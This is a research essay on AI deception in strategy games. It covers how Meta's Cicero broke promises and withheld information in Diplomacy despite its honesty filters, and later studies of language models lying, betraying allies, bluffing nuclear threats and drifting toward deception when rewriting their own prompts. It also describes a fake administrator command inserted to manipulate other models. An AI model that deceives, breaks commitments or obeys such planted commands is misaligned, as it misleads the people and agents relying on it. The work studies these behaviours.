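To learn to follow intents, the language model needed examples of messages paired with plans. Meta had 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games, but no record of what the players were planning when they wrote them. The players' final orders were a poor guide, since a player might have lied in a message or changed plans after sending it. The team therefore trained a separate model to infer the plan that each message implied, using only turns in which the players seemed to have been truthful. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that the team selected these turns by estimating how likely someone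 was to write a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn, and dropping the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

*AI Deception* reports that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data, but only the model that inferred the plans was trained this way. The language model that wrote Cicero's messages also learned from the lies in the data. Each lie was labelled with the move it promised, so a false offer of support became an example of what to write when planning to give support. In a small test, the inferred plan matched the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

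The planner had to predict people, who don't always choose the best move. Simply imitating human orders would have made Cicero easy to fool. Meta AI (2022) gives the example of a player who writes that they are glad Cicero has agreed to leave Paris. In human games such messages usually follow a real agreement, so an imitator might leave Paris even when that was a blunder. The team used an algorithm called piKL, which assumes that each player maximises

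u(π) − λD(π ‖ τ).

Here π is the player's strategy for the turn, u(π) is its expected score, and τ is the strategy that an imitation model predicts from the board and the conversation. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how much that departure costs. The algorithm gives each possible move a a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the score the move would earn on average. Suppose people in a certain position keep an agreement 80% of the time, and breaking it would gain 5% of the game's total score. If λ is 0.05, piKL predicts that the player will keep the agreement about 60% of the time. If λ is 0.01, the prediction falls to 3%.

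Cicero chose its own orders by a similar trade-off, with a λ of only 0.003. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that this gave it "more leeway to deviate" when the most human-like move was poor.

The scores came from a model trained by self-play in games without messages, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. Training therefore never rewarded the language model for a message that helped Cicero win.

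Cicero's filters included sixteen classifiers that looked for nonsense. An intent filter removed any message that made a prediction model rate Cicero's planned orders as less likely. A value filter predicted how the recipient would play after reading each of eight candidate messages, then calculated how well Cicero's planned orders would do against that play. If the results differed enough, which happened about 15% of the time, it discarded the three worst messages.

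### What the design left open

These measures still left Cicero several ways to mislead people. The team didn't publish a list of them, but one can infer them from how Cicero's parts worked together.

Cicero could break a promise without warning. An intent described its plan only at the moment of writing, and nothing in the design required it to tell the other player when the plan changed. The value of λ shows how little it took. Suppose the imitation model gives the promised orders a 90% chance and an attack a 1% chance. The penalty for attacking is then

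0.003 × ln(0.90/0.01) ≈ 0.0135,

so Cicero would attack if doing so raised its expected score by more than about 1.4 percentage points. An average player scores 14.3%. Even if the imitation model gave the attack only one chance in 10,000, a gain of 3 points would be enough.

Kramár and colleagues' Conditional Deviator broke contracts in much the same way, and neither agent accounted for the trust it would lose. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only for the current turn and did not model how its messages might affect relationships later in the game.

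Cicero was also likely to withhold information. Suppose it was about to attack a player who had asked about its plans. An honest warning would help that player defend, so the value filter would tend to remove it. A flat denial would make the planned attack look less likely, so the intent filter would tend to remove it. A vague reply, or a friendly remark about another part of the board, could pass both filters. Brown and colleagues intended at least part of this effect. They compare Diplomacy to rock-paper-scissors, where a player should not reveal that they are about to play rock.

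Some messages could be false when Cicero wrote them. In five test games with an early version, 20 of 1,013 messages contradicted the intent. The intent filter caught 65% of these and removed 24% of the other messages. That would leave 7 contradictory messages among about 760, or 0.9%. At Cicero's usual 130 messages a game, roughly one per game would get through. The estimate is crude because it rests on 20 cases, which the team had also used to tune the filter. Most of these contradictions were probably blunders. A Diplomacy expert reviewed the messages the filter had blocked in five self-play games and found that none of the contradictions would have helped Cicero.

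Promises about later turns were even less reliable. The planner chose Cicero's orders for the current turn, but a model that imitated people filled in the later ones. If Cicero proposed a long alliance, the proposal reflected what a person might plan in that position, and the planner could choose something else on later turns. The intent filter checked only the current turn's orders, so it did not help.

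Finally, intents covered only moves, so whatever the language model wrote about anything else was based only on human examples. Brown and colleagues knew that it invented details about its personal life, earlier games and problems with the website. They blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", to reduce this.

The reward influenced Cicero's messages less than those of the Facebook bargaining agent, which had learned its wording directly from its reward. In Cicero, the reward guided the choice of moves, including moves that broke promises, but affected the wording only indirectly, through the intents and the value filter. The value filter did not check whether a message was true. It was more likely to keep a falsehood that had passed the intent filter if the falsehood led the other player to make a move that suited Cicero.

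### The league games and the team's account

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. They didn't know that one of them was a program until Meta told them after the study. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and won an eight-game tournament within the league.

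Bakhtin and colleagues write that they achieved this while controlling the dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. On the day of the announcement, Lewis wrote on Twitter that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind...", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*.

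In December the team answered questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, in *We're the Meta AI research team behind CICERO*. One member wrote that Cicero didn't always follow through on what it had discussed, but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked on the project, added that it had only ever "lied" by accident. He said you could see that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later. Goff had been able to watch the program's plans, which makes his account somewhat more credible. But the team's own article acknowledges that some messages contradicted the plan from the start, so his account can't be true of every message.

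Noam Brown had been more guarded in Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*. The article reports that early versions of the bot were more openly deceptive and did quite badly, and that it did better after the researchers added filters to make it lie less. "Deception exists on a spectrum," Brown said, and the team was filtering out the most extreme forms because they didn't help. He added that in some situations the bot would "strategically leave out information", such as an attack it was planning.

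It is unclear how much of the improvement came from greater honesty. The filters also removed nonsense and contradictions, which could lose Cicero allies even if they misled no one. Goff told Vice that the language model had to overcome the amount of human lying in its training data. He also said that Cicero performed better even when it told players outright that it was attacking them. If so, the secrets that the value filter protected may have mattered little.

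All these statements came after the league games, but the design shows what the team expected beforehand. They removed apparent lies from the data and checked messages against plans, so they must have thought that a model trained on human players might mislead people. They must also have expected some honest messages to hurt Cicero's position in the game, or they would not have built the value filter. And they deliberately left the planner free to depart from what a person would have done after the same conversation. They therefore seem to have expected Cicero to withhold some information and break some promises, though the design doesn't show how often.

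### What Cicero told other players

Meta released the games, and *AI Deception* describes several exchanges that the original article had not reported. In the most serious one, Cicero was playing France, and people were playing England and Germany. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Cicero proposed to Germany that one of them should invade the North Sea, and Germany agreed to do it. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

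In a summary of their survey, Park, Goldstein and colleagues identify this as Game 438141 and state that repeated deception helped Cicero win it with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. The win alone doesn't show that deception helped, because Cicero usually did well anyway. To show that, they would need to estimate how the game would have gone if England had expected the attack.

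In another exchange, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, which both sides promise to keep their units out of. It soon proposed a joint attack on England to Germany. In the game where Cicero, as Austria, broke its non-aggression agreement with Russia, the Russian player asked why. Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. The planner may have predicted a Russian attack, but the reply is weak evidence of this because intents contained only moves, without the reasons for them. Bakhtin and colleagues say this limited Cicero's ability to explain its actions.

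In the oddest case, a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. *AI Deception* calls this a "bald-faced lie" and suggests that it may have increased the player's trust. The answer was false, and it might have had that effect. But the language model was known to invent personal details, and a person who had lost their connection might have written much the same thing, truthfully or not. The planner also did not consider whether other players believed Cicero was human. The excuse counts as strategic dishonesty only if something selected it because it helped Cicero score.

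When the survey appeared in a journal in 2024, Meta did not contest the claims about Cicero's deceptions, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. The company called Cicero "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to use the work in its products.

### Did Cicero change its mind about the North Sea?

Meta argues that Cicero's messages were sincere when it wrote them and that its plans changed afterwards. This explanation fits the demilitarised zone case reasonably well, since the agreement came before the proposal to attack. *AI Deception* argues that the explanation fails in the North Sea case, because Cicero offered to help England only after planning the invasion with Germany.

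The order of events makes the defence less plausible but doesn't rule it out. Cicero made a new plan after every message, so the plan could have changed between its messages to Germany and England, then changed back. The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* goes through the messages on this assumption and finds the defence technically possible even for the last message to Germany, in which Cicero wrote, "England thinks I'm supporting him". On a generous reading, this line describes what England had concluded from a plan that Cicero had since dropped. The essay still rejects the defence as absurd, because someone whose intentions reverse every few seconds hardly has any.

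Another possibility is that the promise to England already contradicted Cicero's plan when it was written, and the intent filter missed it. The promise was conditional, since Cicero offered to help if anyone invaded, and an intent could list moves but not conditions. The language model may have produced a typical human reassurance that had little to do with the orders it was supposed to reflect. In that case, Cicero neither changed its plan after making the promise nor carried out a plan to deceive England.

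Cicero's intents at the time of each message would help settle this. If the plan behind the message to England included an order to support England, Cicero changed its plan later; otherwise, the promise was false from the start. Park and colleagues argue from the messages alone, which are consistent with both explanations.

Even if the defence is correct, it doesn't make Cicero's behaviour harmless. Suppose Cicero did plan to support England when it wrote. England's reply would then have led the planner to predict that England would rely on that support and leave itself exposed. This would have made an attack more valuable, and the next round of planning might have chosen one for that reason. Cicero could therefore break a promise because the other player had believed it, without having planned to when it made the promise. Cicero then told Germany about England's mistake and did not correct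 it.

Intent therefore affects whether Lewis's statement was accurate, but a promise Cicero did not keep is a broken commitment either way. A few selected exchanges can't refute "largely honest", because it is a claim about how often Cicero was honest.

### How often Cicero broke its commitments

*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, by Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), reports the first systematic count. They ran 24 new games, each with two to four people, and Cicero played the remaining countries. The players knew some of their opponents were programs. Players marked which of their own messages were lies and which messages they received seemed to be lies. Cicero won 20 of the games.

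To find broken commitments, the researchers trained a program to turn each message into a structured description of the moves it mentioned. The program could then compare a promise such as "I will support you into Sweden" with the sender's final orders.

The detector made many mistakes. An expert checked about 4,800 messages and found 28 broken commitments. The detector had caught 20 of them and wrongly flagged 19 other messages. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were broken commitments, was 0.51, and its recall, the share of broken commitments that it caught, was 0.71. The last column of the table gives estimates of the true figures based on these rates, assuming that the detector was equally accurate for people and for Cicero.

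| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Share flagged | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 0.5% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 0.3% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

If the detector was equally accurate for people and Cicero, correcting for its low precision widens the gap between them. That assumption may be wrong, because the detector often misread short agreements such as "Sure", which people and Cicero may not have used equally often.

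The comparison also depends on whether broken commitments are counted per message or per game. Cicero sent about 205 messages per game for each country it played, nearly twice as many as a person did. The detector flagged about 1.3 broken commitments per game for each Cicero and 1.4 for each person. After the correction, Cicero's figure falls to about 0.7, while the figure for people doesn't change. If Cicero had behaved the same way in Meta's league, its 5,277 messages over 40 games would have included between 27 and 40 broken commitments. "Largely honest" is a fair description of that rate per message, but Cicero would still have broken commitments to many opponents.

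The count of broken promises about current moves leaves out some of the disputed behaviour. The detector looked for specific moves and checked only the previous message for context, so it missed lies about alliances and deceptions that developed over a long conversation, and it would not have caught the invented girlfriend. Cicero's design did least to control messages about relationships and later turns, so the count may make Cicero look more honest than it was.

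People trusted Cicero less than these figures suggest. They marked 14.4% of its messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These impressions were not very accurate. In a sample from four games, an expert agreed with players about only five of the 289 messages they had marked as lies. By the end of a game, players could usually tell which opponents were programs, and this may have made them more suspicious of those opponents.

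Cicero's writing may also have made it seem dishonest. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) that Cicero was repeating "things a Diplomacy player has said before" and that its messages didn't reflect what it was doing. In Meta's own earlier test, however, two experts on the team judged unfiltered messages from 126 situations and found 93% of them consistent with Cicero's plan. But a message can be consistent with a plan without revealing much about it, and the plan may change a minute later. A player who sees only friendly messages followed by an unexpected attack could reasonably suspect a lie.

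By their own account, people lied more often to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives about 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for other people, a smaller difference.

The researchers also tested how much Cicero gained from talking by running 180 games, each between seven copies of it, three of which could communicate. Even the most useful kind of message earned them only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages from old games, a difference that could easily have been chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres. If talking made so little difference, lying can't have made much either, at least among copies of Cicero. People may be easier to influence, but in the games against them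 only 10.9% of Cicero's attempts at persuasion succeeded, about half the rate that people achieved with each other.

### What someone could have foreseen

Someone who knew Cicero's design could have predicted most of the kinds of dishonesty it showed. It broke promises because it replanned with only a weak penalty for departing from human-like play, and it withheld information because of the value filter. Invented personal details were a known fault. Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion about promises in *On the Diplomacy AI*, written soon after the announcement, which was after the league games but before the examples in *AI Deception* appeared. He observed that Cicero was programmed not to mislead players on purpose but would readily go back on its word, and that an opponent who knew this could exploit it by checking Cicero's plans every turn. The North Sea exchange was harder to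 foresee, because it required either two quick changes of plan or a failure of the intent filter.

The reward alone would have been a less reliable guide to Cicero's dishonesty. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain asked why anyone would expect such systems not to use deceit if it helped them reach their goals. This reasoning explains why the planner broke agreements, but not why the language model made false statements, which it learned to do from people. *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that, since Cicero played so well, its mixture of honesty and deception must have been close to the best possible. That doesn't follow, because training never adjusted the mixture to improve the score. Cicero could have won through good moves even if it lied too much or too little.

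Nobody could have calculated the rate of broken promises from the design alone, because it depended on how often a better move appeared after a promise. But the team could have measured it before the league began. During development they had played more than 20 games against people and labelled the messages for nonsense. Labelling broken promises too would have taken more work but no new method. If about 1% of messages were broken commitments, ten games would contain around 13 of them, enough to show that the rate was nearer 1% than 5% or 0.1%. The estimate of 0.9% from the intent filter's test results happens to be close to the later figure of 0.76%, but it covers only messages that were false when written, not promises that Cicero made sincerely and then broke.

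It was possible to predict roughly when Cicero would break its promises. It would break one when another set of orders offered a slightly better position, even early in the game, because it did not consider how a betrayed player might retaliate later. The Learned Deviator, which did allow for retaliation, usually waited until late in the game. The league games also always ended after the game year 1908, so no one could punish a betrayal on the last turn. Mowshowitz thought that Cicero took advantage of this, but a commenter pointed out that in the sample game several countries missed easy captures on the final turn. Predicting the exact turn of a betrayal would have required running the planner on the position and the conversation, and even then the next message could have changed the result.

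## Language models in games that reward lying, 2023 to 2026

Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy and trained its parts on that game. Since 2023, many researchers have instead used general-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. They describe a game in a prompt and let the model play without further training.

A language model prompted to play a game already has habits from its training. Its developers first trained it to predict a huge amount of human writing, which includes liars' tricks as well as arguments for keeping one's word. They then trained it to be a useful assistant, usually with some emphasis on honesty. The game's payoffs had no part in this training and are only described in the prompt. They are one part of the setup, along with the earlier training and the prompt's wording.

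A prompted model's false messages are harder to explain than the Facebook bargaining agent's. That agent learned from its own scores, so training could have selected a trick because it raised them. A prompted model's lie may come from reasoning that the lie would help, or from repeating what people tend to write in such situations. A model that researchers train further by rewarding it for winning the game is closer to the earlier agents.

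Early experiments suggested that models' behavior depended on how researchers ran a game as well as on its payoffs. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 finding by Akata and colleagues that GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after one bad experience with another player. In 2024, Poje and colleagues found that models deceived more when they could deliberate in private. Players could not announce their moves in either experiment, so the researchers could not count broken promises.

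### The same instructions in six games

Shi and colleagues added the announcements. In their experiment, five agents play ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent writes a private plan, the agents publicly announce their moves one after another, and then each chooses what to do. The announcements aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs. After each round, the agents see what everyone did and rate how much they trust one another. They see their own ratings when they plan the next round.

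The agents were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Their instructions were to maximise their outcome, and the prompt neither permitted nor forbade lying. But it required the intended action and the planned announcement as separate items, and described the final choice as private. This could easily imply that the action and the announcement might differ.

The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five were copies of the same model.

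| Game | What the players face | Share of announcements broken |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners split the bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal | Llama 98.4%; GPT-5.2 96.7%; Claude 100% in the first round, 6% in the second, then 12–28% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out is fun only if fewer than half of the group go | Llama 98.6% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Someone must pay a cost or everyone loses | Claude 61.9%; GPT-5.2 rose from 10% to 33–38% |
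| Tragedy of the Commons | Each takes up to five fish, and the lake collapses if they take too many | Llama 10.2%; Claude fell from 95% to 41% |
| Public Goods | Each puts up to five tokens into a shared pool, and gains by letting others pay | Llama 83–91%; GPT-5.2 and Claude fell from at least 97% to 10% or less |
| Weakest Link | Everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort, and effort is costly | Claude 0%; GPT-5.2 15.3%; Llama fell from 72% to 10% |

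The payoffs explain some of this. In Weakest Link, the players mostly want the same thing, and an agent that promises high effort and delivers little lowers its own reward too. Under Crawford and Sobel's model, we would expect fairly honest talk, and by the end the agents were fairly honest. In El Farol Bar, the Llama agents nearly always did the opposite of what they announced, although neither lie obviously benefits the liar. An agent that promises to stay at home and then goes encourages others to crowd the bar, and one that promises to go and then stays at home leaves a place for someone else.

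### Two nearly identical rates in one game

Diner's Dilemma shows that a rate of broken promises can reveal little. Shi and colleagues' payoffs fit a formula. If k of the other four diners order the expensive meal, a diner scores 6.8 − 1.2k by ordering it too and 3 − 1.2k by ordering the cheap one. A diner therefore scores 3.8 points more with the expensive meal, whatever the others order. But if all five order it, each scores 2, which is less than the 3 they would each score with cheap meals.

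The GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke almost all their announcements. The GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals but selfishly ordered expensive ones, and scored 2.00 on average. The Llama agents announced expensive meals but generously ordered cheap ones, and scored 2.99.

Neither pattern clearly counts as strategic dishonesty, meaning dishonesty that persists because it raises the agent's score. The Llama agents' announcements concealed an order that lowered each agent's score by 3.8 points a round. The GPT-5.2 agents' false promises look like attempts to exploit the others, but the others were ordering expensive meals anyway, so the promises gained no points.

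Someone who knew only the payoffs could have predicted that calculating players would order expensive meals and score 2, but not what they would announce. If one order is best regardless of what others do, no announcement should change a rational listener's choice, so honest and dishonest announcements are both compatible with equilibrium.

In the first round of games that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 agents, agents of both models promised cheap meals and ordered expensive ones about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they all announced expensive meals and ordered them, but their orders and scores hadn't changed. The GPT-5.2 agents had made false promises for all ten rounds when they played only with copies of themselves, but they stopped within three rounds in the mixed groups.

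Llama scored poorly when it played with other models. A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 points among four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. If the other four always ordered expensive meals, these scores imply that the Llama agent ordered the cheap meal in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Speaking last, after all the others had made their promises, lowered its scores.

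Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. This fits the results from the mixed groups but is hard to reconcile with those from the all-Llama groups, where each agent ordered a cheap meal even though the others had announced expensive ones. The agents may have responded more to the others' orders in earlier rounds than to their announcements.

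### Planned and unplanned deviations

The private plans help separate lies from changes of mind, which nobody could do with Cicero's published messages. Shi and colleagues count a broken announcement as premeditated if the agent had already planned something different before making the announcement and then followed that plan. In the conditions with the highest rates, more than 90% of broken announcements were premeditated.

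GPT-5.2 was an exception in Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5% of its broken announcements were premeditated. The agents announced in turn, so an early speaker could learn that someone else was willing to volunteer and then withdraw its own offer. That would be a broken commitment but not a lie, like the changes of mind that Meta attributed to Cicero.

A plan is only text that the model wrote because the prompt asked for it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plan may not reflect the computation that produced the action, and they call their measure self-reported.

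*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study by three of the same researchers, tested nine models in one-round games. The researchers assigned the announcements, so an agent that broke one had not chosen to make it. They used a language model to rate whether the agents' reasoning, in 20,428 cases, showed that they noticed they were contradicting their announcements. The ratings ranged from no mention of the announcement to strategic remarks, such as that nobody could observe the choice.

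One-round games can be a misleading guide to how an agent will behave over ten rounds. In the first round of Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement, as did the other two models. Claude differed from them only from the second round on, after the agents had seen how everyone had behaved.

### Diplomacy without special training

In 2025, the media company Every organised dozens of Diplomacy games between language models, some lasting 36 hours. According to Every's *Would your LLM ever lie to you*, OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners, while Claude models preferred peace, even when it led to certain defeat. The makers' launch notice on Product Hunt, *AI Diplomacy*, adds that Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone".

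The organisers chose these highlights and gave no count of promises kept or broken. But if the highlights are roughly right, two models with the same rules and the same aim differed sharply in how much they lied. Diplomacy allows lying but does not require it, and nobody could have predicted from the rules alone which model would lie.

Several of the builders then turned the project into a research tool. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. They kept instructions in the prompts for these games to a minimum to avoid steering the models' behaviour. They report that promises, scheming and betrayal appeared without any training on the game.

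In these games, o3 appears less prone to betrayal. Other players stayed on good terms with it even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's reluctance to take territory from allies was holding it back. To test this, they ran the same comparison without messages, and o3 outscored Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, by 3.1 points on a scale that combines survival, supply centres and early victory. Its lead with messages was only 0.65 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

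If o3 had mainly used its promises to set up betrayals, one might expect talking to have increased its lead. But Kimi-K2 may have gained more from talking than o3 did. The opponents also differed. Every's games put strong models against one another, while this comparison used six copies of a weak one. In a separate analysis of four models, Duffy and colleagues found that some changed their behaviour dramatically against stronger opponents.

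The prompt made a large difference too. Mistral-Small, another small model, initially ordered its units to hold their positions 58.9% of the time. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times in increasingly aggressive language, ending with slogans such as "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", and the figure fell to 24.1%. With the final version, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. The researchers were trying to improve play, not to encourage lying. A forecaster who had seen only the rules of Diplomacy would have missed the prompt's effect.

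In one experiment, they did order a model to lie. They set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey which method of persuasion to use. Lying and sincere apology both won over opponents far more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. In another version, Turkey could insert a fake command from an administrator ordering the recipient to obey. The fake command succeeded about as often as the best ordinary method, but shifted recipients' attitudes more than twice as much.

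The results measure how well a lie works when a model has to tell one, not how often it would choose to lie. They do show why the listener matters for a forecast of dishonesty. Mistral-Small played all the powers that Turkey had to persuade. If a sincere apology works on it as well as an ordinary lie, a model has little to gain from telling that lie. The fake command offers a much larger advantage, which would disappear if the listener ignored such commands.

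### Threats, deadlines and hidden roles

For *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London put three models in charge of fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, they could publicly signal one intention and then do something else. The models played 21 games and produced about 760,000 words of reasoning.

Claude almost always did what it had signalled while the stakes were low. Once the conflict escalated, its actions regularly went further than its signals, and its rivals were slow to notice. In one game it signalled conventional action and launched a nuclear attack. It reasoned that its earlier behaviour had probably led the enemy to expect restraint, and that the escalation "exploits that miscalculation". Sobel's 1985 model of an enemy who builds a reputation as a friend describes the same pattern, so the payoffs gave some reason to expect it, although the other two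 language models had the same opportunity.

GPT-5.2 usually matched its actions to its words and avoided escalation, and opponents learned to exploit this. When a scenario had a deadline, it switched to sudden, massive nuclear attacks. Google's Gemini acted unpredictably and wrote that it was projecting "an image of unpredictable bravado" while calculating coldly.

The theory of repeated games predicts more betrayal near a known end. GPT-5.2 fits that prediction, but Claude fits it less well, because Payne found its deceptions masterly only in the scenarios without a deadline. It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 was being deceptive. Its opponents did have false expectations. Gemini, for example, studied GPT-5.2's record and predicted that it would stay passive, just before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini. But these expectations came from a record of real restraint, and the reasoning Payne quotes is about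 the danger of falling behind, not about having lulled anyone.

These characters could partly reflect a few memorable games, since only 21 were played across three models and several scenarios. *Age of LLM* (2026) covers 15 models in a two-player war game where each side sees only part of the map. The prompt contained little besides the rules and suggested no strategy. The players could send each other free, non-binding messages.

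Late in a match, 28% of the messages from losing players contained threats the players could not carry out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's "inverted signalling" predicts this form of bluff, since a weak player wants to look strong. The models also announced silo construction less often (14% of the time) than tank production (41%) or attacks (22%). *Age of LLM* treats this as consistent with concealment but not proof of it, because a model might also leave out a silo by accident, or build it at a point in the game when it communicates less. Each model had its own recognisable messaging style, which was stable across matches.

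In some games, a player cannot win honestly. In Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of the party game Werewolf, a small evil team hides among the good players. One evil player, the Demon, kills someone each night, and by day everyone votes on whom to execute. The evil players know who their teammates are and have to invent a cover story. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) ran 386 games with copies of one model as the good team and copies of another as the evil team.

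GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, ranked first. Patel estimates that it would win about 92% of its games against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. In one game, the Astra copy playing the Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who can learn who might be evil. An evil teammate whose power did not depend on staying alive suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed the teammate, and one used a power to confirm that he had been evil. This made the Demon's cover story seem true, and the evil team won.

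Anyone who knew the rules could have predicted that the evil players would lie about their roles, but it would have been much harder to predict that one would arrange its own execution to make a lie believable. The ranking combines how well models lie, work together and detect lies into one number. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* also ranks models by how well they play Werewolf. A high place in either ranking doesn't show that a model would lie in a game where lying was optional.

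### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Prompted models can also adapt without changing their weights, by rewriting the instructions they work from. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 50 bidding contests. In each contest, two agents compete for a client's contract, and each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timetable. The client, played by GPT-4o, chooses a winner based only on the agents' statements. Another copy of GPT-4o, which can see the private profiles, counts the false claims.

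The researchers used two versions of the prompt, one that explicitly allowed deception and one that didn't mention it. The table gives results for contests in which each agent made a single bid, before any rewriting.

| Model | Contests with a false claim, lying allowed | Contests with a false claim, lying not mentioned | False claims per contest, lying allowed | False claims per contest, lying not mentioned |
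|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 94% | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 90% | 3.40 | 3.06 |
| Qwen3-Max | 94% | 88% | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Kimi-K2 | 94% | 88% | 3.88 | 3.54 |
| Grok-4 | 90% | 86% | 3.42 | 3.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 84% | 3.17 | 3.02 |

Permission made little difference, because the models nearly always made false claims anyway. They also behaved much more alike than the models in Diner's Dilemma. The incentive to lie was unusually plain, since an agent's only goal was to be chosen, the client could not check anything, and a liar could not be punished in a later contest.

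The extra lying brought no clear benefit. All six models won 12% or fewer of these contests under either prompt. In longer exchanges between Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Max, the reported win rate was 80% when the prompt did not mention lying and 66% when the prompt allowed it. Ying and colleagues see this as evidence that restraint works better. But with only 50 contests in each condition, the 14-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points.

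In the next stage, an agent reviewed a finished session, drew a lesson from it, and rewrote its own instructions. When lying was allowed, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made more false claims than before. Ying and colleagues also tested the agents with guidance towards honesty, guidance towards deception, and no guidance. They report that unguided agents drifted towards deception, and that deceptive strategies carried over to new kinds of contract better than honest strategies did.

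The paper describes deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a biological term for a strategy that rivals cannot displace once most of a population uses it. The experiment can't establish this, because each agent revised its instructions only once. Most contests already contained a false claim, so the increase in deception was mainly in the amount of lying. The higher win rate doesn't show how much the additional lies contributed, because an agent that has just studied a lost bid may write a better one for other reasons.

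### Models trained on hidden-role games

Reinforcement learning does not involve thinking about why a game was lost, which an agent can do when it rewrites its instructions. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to small language models in six games of hidden roles or hidden knowledge, including Werewolf, Avalon, Secret Hitler and Spyfall. One player learned while the others stayed fixed. It alternated between good and evil roles and received 1 point if its side won and 0 if it lost.

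Training mostly failed to produce better players of any kind, although someone reasoning from incentives alone would have expected better liars, since evil players were rewarded for misleading the group. In Werewolf, the win rate reached 88% at one point and then fell back to 38%. In Spyfall, it stayed around 40% for most of the training. The best results were in Secret Hitler, with a win rate of about 61%. In that game, elections and policy votes give players firmer evidence about who belongs to which team.

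Zhang and colleagues blame the reward, which arrives once per game and depends on everything that happened in it. Training therefore makes a convincing lie less likely if the player's side loses for some other reason, and a careless remark more likely if its side happens to win. The result counts against the claim by Chen and colleagues that capable systems with an incentive to deceive inevitably do so, but only weakly, because these models were small. The researchers also did not count lies, and the curves average over good and evil roles, so a model could have become more deceptive without winning more often.

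More specific rewards worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model for working out who was on which side in Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. Models also learned to influence votes and team approvals when the reward depended directly on changing other players' decisions, although these gains were more sensitive to the details of the setup. A villager can influence a vote by pointing out real evidence, but an evil player's influence usually involves lying. A designer who rewards influence therefore has more reason to expect skilled deception than one who rewards only winning, even if the game's rules are the same.

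The same approach can favour honesty. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Among Us, in which an impostor secretly kills crew members and the survivors discuss who did it, then vote. Before and after each message, the program asked every crew member whom they would vote for. It rewarded the speaker if the message moved the other crew members towards the real impostor. Separately, it trained crew members to identify the impostor from the discussion.

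The trained crews won twice as often as crews that had learned by standard reinforcement learning. They learned to accuse suspects directly and cite evidence. In theory, communication should be most informative when everyone wants the same thing, as crew members do and as the related robots that evolved to signal food did.

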